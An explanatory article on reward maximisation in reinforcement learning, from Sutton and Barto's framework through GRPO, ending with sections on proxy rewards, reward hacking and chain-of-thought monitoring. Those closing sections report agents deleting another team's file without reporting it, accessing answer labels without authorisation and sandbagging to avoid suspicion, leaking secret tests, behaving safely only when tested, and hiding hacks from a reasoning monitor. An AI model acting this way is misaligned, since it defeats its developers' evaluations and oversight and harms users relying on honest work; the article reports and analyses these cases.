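# Reward maximisation in reinforcement learning, and its trouble with sparse and noisy rewards

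## Reward maximisation as Sutton and Barto set it out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, without anyone showing the agent what to do. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and developers use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

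The standard account of the field is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 1998, with a second edition in 2018. The book sets out the problem, its mathematics and the main families of algorithms (Sutton and Barto, 2018). The Association for Computing Machinery gave Sutton and Barto its 2024 Turing Award for the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025).

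Most machine learning is supervised, meaning that somebody supplies the right answer for each training example and the program adjusts until its own answers match. Harry Klopf, whom Sutton and Barto credit with reviving research on trial-and-error learning in the 1970s, thought that researchers had come to study supervised learning almost exclusively and had lost sight of behaviour that aims at a result. Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, which identifies the correct action whatever the learner did. A reward is evaluative because it measures how good the chosen action was, without showing whether it was the best or worst available. A student who gets an essay back marked "6 out of 10" with no comments is in a similar position, and can only find out whether a different essay would score higher by writing one.

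Delay makes reward maximisation harder. An action can change the agent's next situation and, through it, every later reward, so the immediate reward may be a poor guide to how good the action was. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the losing mistake on move 12. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward is the problem of credit assignment, and much of the mathematics below deals with it.

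### The recycling robot

Sutton and Barto illustrate their vocabulary with a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has sensors for finding cans, an arm for picking them up, a bin and a rechargeable battery. The agent is only the part of the control system that makes the high-level choices. Everything else is the environment, including the robot's own wheels, arm and battery, because whatever the agent cannot change at will counts as outside it. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, even if it takes place inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it.

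The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. Here it is only the battery level, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) to go back and recharge. The reward is the single number the agent receives after an action. The robot gets +1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every time.

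Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives the state $S_t$ and selects an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process, and a single function describes how the environment responds:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s',\ R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s,\ A_{t-1} = a\}$$

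The function $p$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends on nothing earlier than $s$ and $a$. This is the Markov property, and Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If an old battery drained faster than a new one, "high" and "low" would no longer be enough as states, and the designer would have to add the battery's age.

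The robot's whole environment fits in a small table. The book uses symbols for the probabilities and the yield of cans, so the numbers here are illustrative.

| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 0.5 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | 0.5 | −3 |
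| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

### The return and the reward hypothesis

The agent's objective is not the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the return. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximises only the next reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count for more.

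Discounting can keep the return finite in tasks that have no natural end. Some tasks break up into separate attempts, such as games or trips through a maze, which the book calls episodes, and the plain sum of rewards over an episode is finite. But in a task that never ends, a robot that earned 1 on every step would have an infinite return under any policy that kept it running, so nobody could rank one such policy above another by its return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same rewards add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

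Discounting can also change what the agent has reason to learn. In one of the book's exercises, a robot in a maze earns +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It shows no improvement over time because an escape brings the same return whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A discount rate below 1, or a reward of −1 for every step in the maze, makes a quick escape worth more.

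This approach rests on an assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. "Scalar" means a single number, and "expected value" means the average over possible random outcomes. Some goals may not fit this form, but many do. Researchers have rewarded walking robots in proportion to their forward motion, and for chess the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

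### Value functions

A value function estimates the return to expect. For a policy $\pi$, the value of a state is the average return from that state onward if the agent keeps to $\pi$, and the value of an action is the average return if the agent takes that action first and keeps to $\pi$ afterwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s] \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid A_t = a,\ S_t = s]$$

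What makes values useful is that they depend on one another in a simple way. The return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so the value of a state equals the average next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. This is the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

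For the best possible policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum, since the best policy takes the best action:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_*(s')\,]$$

With the robot's table and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is a pair of equations in two unknowns. If the best policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, the low state is worth $0.9\,v(\text{high})$ and the high state is worth $2 + 0.9\,[0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})]$. The solution is about 13.79 for high and 12.41 for low. The other actions are worth less, which confirms that this policy is best. On a low battery, waiting would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 12.41$, or about 12.17, and searching about 11.29. On a high battery, waiting would be worth about 13.41.

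When the battery is low, recharging is the better choice even though it earns nothing and waiting earns 1 immediately, because recharging leads to a state from which more reward follows. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ would ignore that later reward and wait for ever. The value function summarises future reward in a single number for each state, so an agent that has the optimal values can act well in the long run by looking only one step ahead.

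Solving the equations directly is seldom possible, because it requires an accurate model of the environment, a state with the Markov property and enough computing power. Sutton and Barto point out that backgammon, with about $10^{20}$ states, would have taken the fastest computers of the time thousands of years to solve. Most reinforcement learning methods instead approximate the solution, using the agent's experience in place of the function $p$.

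### Exploration against exploitation

Experience gives information only about actions that have been tried. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value exploits what it has learned, but it may never discover that another action is better. A single choice cannot both exploit and explore, so an agent that explores by trying other actions usually receives less immediate reward.

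Sutton and Barto isolate this conflict in a problem with only one state, the "bandit", named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The agent faces ten levers, each with its own unknown average reward, and estimates each average from the rewards that lever has given so far. They generated 2,000 such problems at random and ran different methods for 1,000 pulls on each. A purely greedy method, which always pulled the lever with the highest estimate, levelled off at a reward of about 1 per pull, where the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples from the best lever were low and it never tried that lever again.

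The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and picks at random among all the actions with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the agent usually found the best lever early, but it could never pull that lever more than 91% of the time, because a tenth of its choices stayed random. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it improved more slowly but would eventually do better than with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A designer can also start with a high $\varepsilon$ and lower it as the estimates improve.

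Epsilon-greedy choice is crude because, when it explores, it tries a hopeless action as readily as a promising one. The book's upper-confidence-bound method adds a bonus to each estimate that grows with the uncertainty about it. This method generally beat epsilon-greedy on the ten levers, but Sutton and Barto found it hard to extend to problems with many states. Epsilon-greedy is still used because it works on almost any problem.

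The lever problem also introduces the form that nearly every value-learning rule takes. To keep a running average, the agent does not have to store old rewards. It only has to move its estimate part of the way towards each new one:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \text{step size} \times (\text{target} - \text{old estimate})$$

If the step size for the $n$th sample is $1/n$, the estimate is the ordinary average of the samples. If the step size is constant, recent samples count for more than older ones, and the estimate never settles completely. But a constant step size suits problems that change over time, as most reinforcement learning problems do, if only because the agent's policy keeps changing.

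### Temporal-difference learning

In a problem with many states, what should the target be? The obvious candidate is the actual return, which the agent knows once the attempt is over. Methods that use it are called Monte Carlo methods. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After a single step it builds a target out of the reward that has just arrived and the current estimate for the next state:

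$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ (alpha) is the step size and $V$ is the agent's table of estimates. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning with a drive home from work. When you leave the office, you expect the drive to take 30 minutes. After 25 minutes you are stuck in a traffic jam and expect to need another 25, for a total of 50. Monte Carlo learning can't revise the original estimate until you get home, but temporal-difference learning can start moving it from 30 towards 50 while you are still in the jam.

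For example, suppose an agent in a small corridor starts in square A, moves to square B, then reaches the goal, where the attempt ends. The only reward is 1, on the step from B to the goal. Here $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and both estimates start at 0.

On the first attempt, the step from A to B gives no reward and B's estimate is still 0, so A's estimate stays at 0. The step from B to the goal gives a reward of 1, so B's estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the target of 1. On the second attempt, the target for A is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so A's estimate rises halfway from 0 to that target, reaching 0.225. B's estimate again rises halfway to 1, from 0.5 to 0.75.

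| After attempt | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | approaches 0.9 | approaches 1 |

The reward spreads backwards one step per successful attempt, so in a corridor of ten squares, the estimate for the starting square would not change until the tenth.

A Monte Carlo learner has no such lag. It would compute a return of 0.9 from A on the first attempt and raise A to 0.45 at once. Sutton and Barto use eight short records to show why the delay can be worth accepting. In one record, the process starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0 and ends with reward 0. In the other seven it starts in B, and it ends with reward 1 six times and with reward 0 once. The natural estimate of B's value is 6/8, or 0.75. Monte Carlo averaging gives A a value of 0, because the only attempt that began in A earned nothing. Temporal-difference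 learning, run repeatedly over the same records without discounting, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. If the process has the Markov property, the second estimate is likely to predict future attempts better, even though the first fits the existing data perfectly.

This is an argument about efficient use of data, and Sutton and Barto's small experiments support it. On a random walk over five squares, temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to the true values than Monte Carlo estimates. They add that nobody had proved that either method is faster in general. Designers can also use eligibility traces to work between the two methods. These traces keep a fading record of recently visited states and pass a share of each error back to all of them, so a reward reaches further back in one attempt. The book recommends them as an early defence against long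 delays.

### Q-learning

Values of states are not enough to choose actions unless the agent can predict where each action leads. Chris Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, avoids the need for prediction by estimating the value of each action in each state:

$$\text{target} = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) \qquad Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[\,\text{target} - Q(S_t, A_t)\,]$$

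This is the temporal-difference update, except that the target uses the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent then takes. The estimates therefore approach the values of the optimal policy even while the agent behaves differently, such as when it explores. They converge to those values if they are kept in a table, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

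That separation between the policy the agent learns about and the policy it follows can reduce the reward it collects during training. Sutton and Barto place an agent on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning learned the correct values for the shortest route and followed it, but occasionally fell when it made a random move. A related algorithm, Sarsa, updates its estimates using the next action the agent takes instead of the best one, so they include the risk of random moves. It learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training. Gradually reducing $\varepsilon$ would have led both algorithms to the shortest route.

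### Policy gradients and the baseline

Q-learning derives its behaviour from a table or network of values. Policy-gradient methods drop this detour and adjust the policy itself. The policy is now a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (theta), typically the weights of a neural network, and its output is a probability for each action. The classic algorithm, REINFORCE, runs a complete attempt and then makes this update for each action in it:

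$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[\,G_t - b(S_t)\,]\,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter on language-model training, describes such an update as the product of two parts. The gradient term at the end gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. The number in front measures how good the outcome was. A positive number makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the number sets the size of the change.

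The term $b(S_t)$ is the baseline, a reference level for the return. The difference $G_t - b(S_t)$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better this attempt did than the reference. To see what the baseline is for, suppose an agent chooses between searching, which returns 10, and waiting, which returns 6, with equal probability. Its policy stores one preference score per action and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula (the "soft-max"), and the step size is 0.1.

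Without a baseline, the preference for searching rises by 0.5 when the agent searches and falls by 0.3 when it waits, because the return of 6 from waiting is still positive and so reinforces waiting. The preference for searching rises by 0.1 on average, but each update is large and half of them go the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 8, the average return, gives searching an advantage of +2 and waiting an advantage of −2. Searching then raises the preference for searching by 0.1, and so does waiting, because its negative advantage makes waiting less likely. The average change is still 0.1, but the updates no longer vary.

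In general, a baseline that does not depend on the action can change the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to zero. Sutton and Barto found that REINFORCE learned much faster on their test corridor with a learned state value as the baseline than without one. The baseline let them use a step size sixteen times as large.

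The same test corridor shows why adjusting probabilities can be useful. It has three squares that look identical to the agent, and in the middle one the controls are reversed, so that "right" moves left. Epsilon-greedy choice with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ almost always picks the same action, so it takes more than 44 steps on average at best. The best policy goes right with a probability of about 0.59 and takes about 11.6 steps on average. A policy-gradient method can find that probability, but an action-value method has no natural way to do so.

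Actor–critic methods combine the two families. A policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) learn together, and the temporal-difference error replaces $G_t - b(S_t)$. The agent can then learn during an attempt instead of after it, but errors in the critic introduce some bias. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor–critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. It was the usual choice when developers began to train chatbots from human feedback.

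### GRPO: comparing attempts with each other

Language models fit the framework with a little adjustment. The prompt is the starting state, the model is the policy, and many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action with one reward at the end. The critic is harder to adapt. In PPO it is typically another model about as large as the one being trained, so it takes up memory and computing time. It also has to predict the outcome from every point in the text, even though the reward comes only at the end.

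*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does away with the critic. For each question the current policy makes a group of $G$ attempts. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an attempt is then its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

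$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. The algorithm then applies a policy gradient with two safeguards. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from changing a token's probability too much in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy.

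GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the average reward of enough attempts at one prompt as a Monte Carlo estimate of the value function at that prompt. GRPO therefore replaces a learned estimate of the value function with a fresh sample. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per prompt than other methods need, because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with the others in its group. DeepSeek's researchers used 64 attempts per prompt.

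If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of such rewards as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, for $k$ successes in a group of $G$ attempts. Here it is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. Dividing each reward's difference from the average by this standard deviation gives each success an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero, since the two successes total $+3.46$ and the six failures total $-3.46$.

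Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G - 1$ instead of $G$. *SPPO* (2026) includes this correction in its derivation. It hardly matters in large groups, but with eight attempts it shrinks the advantages slightly, to about +1.62 and −0.54.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, if $p$ is the share of successes, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. One success in eight would have an advantage of about +2.65. If six of the eight succeeded, the magnitudes in the example would swap, giving +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure.

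GRPO tends to learn more from a group in which about half the attempts succeed than from one in which successes are rare. Averaged over the group, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of a success and that of a failure. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the attempts succeed. It falls to about 0.33 with one success in eight, and to zero when all attempts fail or all succeed, which leaves nothing to compare. The variant Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example are $r_i$ minus the average, or +0.75 and −0.25. The group's update is then proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so lopsided groups contribute even less.

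*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training on worked solutions. The GRPO training used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with a learned reward model as the grader. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy also rose on Chinese-language tests that had no counterpart in the GRPO training questions. These results are modest by later standards, but they required no new worked solutions.

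Temporal-difference learning, policy gradients and GRPO work differently, but all three change behaviour only in response to differences in reward. The reward can therefore hinder learning in two ways. It can be sparse, meaning that it is zero or otherwise uninformative on nearly all steps or attempts. It can also be noisy, meaning that it differs from how good the behaviour actually was, either by chance or because the grader makes mistakes.

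## Writing a goal as a reward

Sutton and Barto's main rule for choosing a reward is to reward the result and leave the method to the agent. A chess program, for example, should earn reward only for winning. If it also earns reward for capturing pieces or holding the centre of the board, it may learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game, because captures are now part of its goal.

A designer who knows that captures usually help can still use that knowledge. Sutton and Barto suggest putting it into the agent's first guess at the value function:

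$$\hat{v}(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $v_0(s)$ is the designer's guess at the value of state $s$, $\mathbf{x}(s)$ is a list of numbers that describe the state, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights that learning adjusts. If the weights start at zero, the first estimate equals the designer's guess, and experience then corrects it. Suppose the designer overrates capturing the queen. If this mistake is in $v_0$, it slows training somewhat, but the estimate falls as the agent loses games. Adding an extra reward for the capture does lasting damage, because the agent receives that reward every time it takes a queen.

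### The maze exercise

The size and sign of a reward matter too. In Sutton and Barto's maze exercise, the agent receives +1 for escaping, with no discounting. The table compares this reward with three alternatives.

| Reward | Return if it escapes in 10 steps | In 200 steps | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the exit, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 at the exit, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.387 | 0.0000000008 | 0 |
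| −1 per step, no discounting | −10 | −200 | falls without limit |
| +1 per step, no discounting | 10 | 200 | grows without limit |

With discounting, saving steps increases the return mainly when the route is already short. A robot that needs 200 steps would gain little more than a billionth of a point by saving ten of them. With a reward of −1 per step, saving ten steps always increases the return by 10.

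The last row is the third with 2 added to every reward, which makes staying in the maze the best policy. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the return of an $n$-step attempt by $n \times c$, so a positive $c$ favours long attempts. In a task that never ends, the same change adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, so the policies keep their ranking.

A penalty of one point per step can make failing early score higher than succeeding. Suppose the exit is 50 steps away, and a pit that also ends the attempt is three steps away. Falling into the pit returns −3 and escaping returns −50. The designer has to add a penalty for the pit, or a reward for reaching the exit, of more than 47 points before escape becomes the better choice.

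Designers usually find such traps by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. Sutton and Barto describe a way to automate the search, in which an outer program proposes rewards, trains an agent on each and scores the results by the designer's true goal. In experiments of this kind in 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto showed that the best reward for an agent is not always the designer's own goal, because the agent has limited time, information and computing power. Animals similarly cannot directly sense how nutritious most foods are, so a liking for certain tastes serves them better than a goal of good nutrition would.

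### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. Because outcomes are partly random, the preference also has to rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. They prove that a reward of the usual kind can express the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of these are the standard axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s.

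Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. A hospital breaks this axiom if it considers it impossible to compare a plan that saves more patients with one that treats patients more fairly. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent hospital would switch plans for any trivial improvement and this hospital would not.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which committees can easily produce. If three engineers rank a fast robot, a quiet one and an economical one in different orders and settle each pair by majority vote, the group may prefer fast to quiet, quiet to economical and economical to fast. No assignment of numbers to the three robots can match these preferences.

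The independence axiom requires that a preference between two outcomes stay the same when each is placed in the same gamble. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate". A concern for fair procedure can violate this axiom. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients. Its designer is indifferent about who gets the dose but would rather the robot tossed a coin than always chose the first patient. If the two outcomes have equal reward, the coin toss has the same expected reward, so no reward for the outcomes can make the toss strictly better.

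Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is collecting one extra drink can, B is collecting no extra can, and C is a person's death. If a designer would accept no risk of death, however small, for an extra can, no such mixture exists. A very large penalty for a death can approximate this preference, but with any finite penalty, the extra can will outweigh a small enough risk of death.

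These four axioms are enough for a number $u$ assigned to each history to capture the preference. The reward for a step can then be the resulting change in $u$. But that reward may depend on the entire history, and the agent and its designer may both lack the memory to compute it. The algorithms described earlier assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

Bowling and colleagues' new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes that gap. Suppose the designer prefers history A to history B by 6 units, and the same extra step $t$ comes before both. The axiom requires the gap to become $\gamma(t) \times 6$, where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step but not on A or B. At $\gamma(t) = 0.9$ the gap would be 5.4. A preference for variety breaks the axiom. If a patrol robot should visit the north yard first, but should prefer the south yard once it has been to the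 north, an earlier visit to the north reverses the preference. That would take a negative $\gamma(t)$. Given all five axioms, the worth of a history takes a familiar form:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the recursion for the return, with a discount that may vary from step to step. The theorem also determines the reward $r$ except for its scale. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant can change it, as it did in the maze.

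Bowling and colleagues extend the result to cases where the history is the designer's rather than the agent's. The designer sees more than the agent does and sends it the rewards, as anyone who grades a model's answers does.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proposed that a task could be defined as a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best. For some tasks, none does. The following example has the same structure as one of their counterexamples. An agent passes two junctions, its turns do not affect where it goes next, and the designer wants it to turn the same way at both. Left–left must beat left–right, so turning left at the second junction must earn more than turning right. But right–right must also beat right–left, which requires the opposite, so no Markov reward can meet both conditions.

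A designer can resolve the contradiction by enlarging the state. If the agent's observation at the second junction includes its first turn, a reward of +1 for repeating that turn is enough. The same change works for the patrol robot. Many goals that seem impossible to express as a scalar reward can be expressed when the reward can depend on more of the agent's history.

Some of the other counterexamples are less troubling than they look. Bowling and colleagues point out that in one type, the agent could achieve its goal only by experiencing outcomes that cannot occur. They also object to defining a goal by the behaviour that achieves it, because this leaves the agent with nothing to work out.

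### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, hypothesising that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". A squirrel that maximises a simple reward for satisfying its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels, so perception, memory and social skill all arise because they help it maximise that one reward.

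Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that the reward signal should have several components. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot gets +1 for a can and −3 for a rescue, so the designer has decided before training that one rescue cancels out three cans. If rescues later become a bigger problem, the designer has to change the reward and train the robot again. An agent that had learned separate estimates for cans and rescues could apply the new weighting to those estimates. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a single objective poses unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if that objective makes it intelligent.

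If a designer's trade-offs are known and satisfy all five axioms, a scalar reward can represent them fully. Separate reward components help when the trade-offs are still unsettled, or when the designer wants a limit that no amount of other benefit can outweigh, which violates the continuity axiom. Whether maximising a simple reward in a rich world would in practice produce every ability of an intelligent creature is a separate empirical question that no theorem about preferences can settle.

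### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Even a goal that satisfies every axiom may be impossible to measure. Nobody can compute whether an essay is helpful or a program is well made, so developers use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two common sources of this reward for language models. Developers can train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, or check outcomes automatically, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution.

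Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It differs from a grader's ordinary mistakes, which can occur without the policy seeking them out. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A grader that measured only free space would have given it full marks.

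More capable models have found subtler methods. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The paper also cites a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

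### What happens when training pushes a proxy too far

The classic study measuring this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2022. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its outputs, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the large model.

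The proxy's score kept rising. The true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For "best-of-$n$" selection, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the true score followed a simple curve:

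$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies allowed higher true scores.

The curve falls because the proxy's score is the true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring answer among a handful of ordinary ones is probably good, but the highest-scoring among many thousands may have an unusually large error in its favour. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because each update makes such answers more common, which produces more variations on them.

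*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) later showed mathematically that a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-$n$, produces the same rise and then fall in true quality when the score is imperfect. But developers can't rely on a fall in true quality to warn them of reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four training games that contained deliberate loopholes. In one, models learned to behave safely in situations that resembled a test and unsafely in realistic ones. Models took shortcuts more often as they became more capable, even alongside real improvement, so a developer who tracked only task performance could have missed the increase in cheating.

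### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

One apparent remedy is to penalise a model whenever it shows signs of cheating. These signs are often easy to find in a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read another's chain of thought during programming tasks. This caught far more reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

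Using the same signs as part of the reward, however, can reinforce hacks that the model never mentions. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem: an honest success, an honest failure, a hack that it discusses openly and a hack that it never mentions. The grader cannot detect a hack from the final answer, but it penalises any hack that the reasoning reveals. The honest success and the unmentioned hack earn 1, and the other two attempts earn 0. Under GRPO, the attempts that earn 1 have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1, so training reinforces the unmentioned hack as strongly as the honest success.

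In October 2026 Google reported that something like this had happened by mistake. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and produced no production model, so the figures do not describe the training of Gemini 4 Argon itself.

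Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

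Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the other run, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, because a flawed reward can teach hacking without any penalty on reasoning.

### Whether the agent wants the reward

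An agent trained with reward does not necessarily want reward, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a policy-gradient update, the reward is a number that multiplies a change to the policy's parameters. It strengthens whatever computation came before it. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or contain any idea of reward. On this view, reward shapes an agent much as breeding shapes a dog. A sheepdog herds because breeders chose dogs that herded, and it has no notion of the breeders' criteria.

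An experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits Turner's account. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It had learned to run right, not to pursue the coin or the reward.

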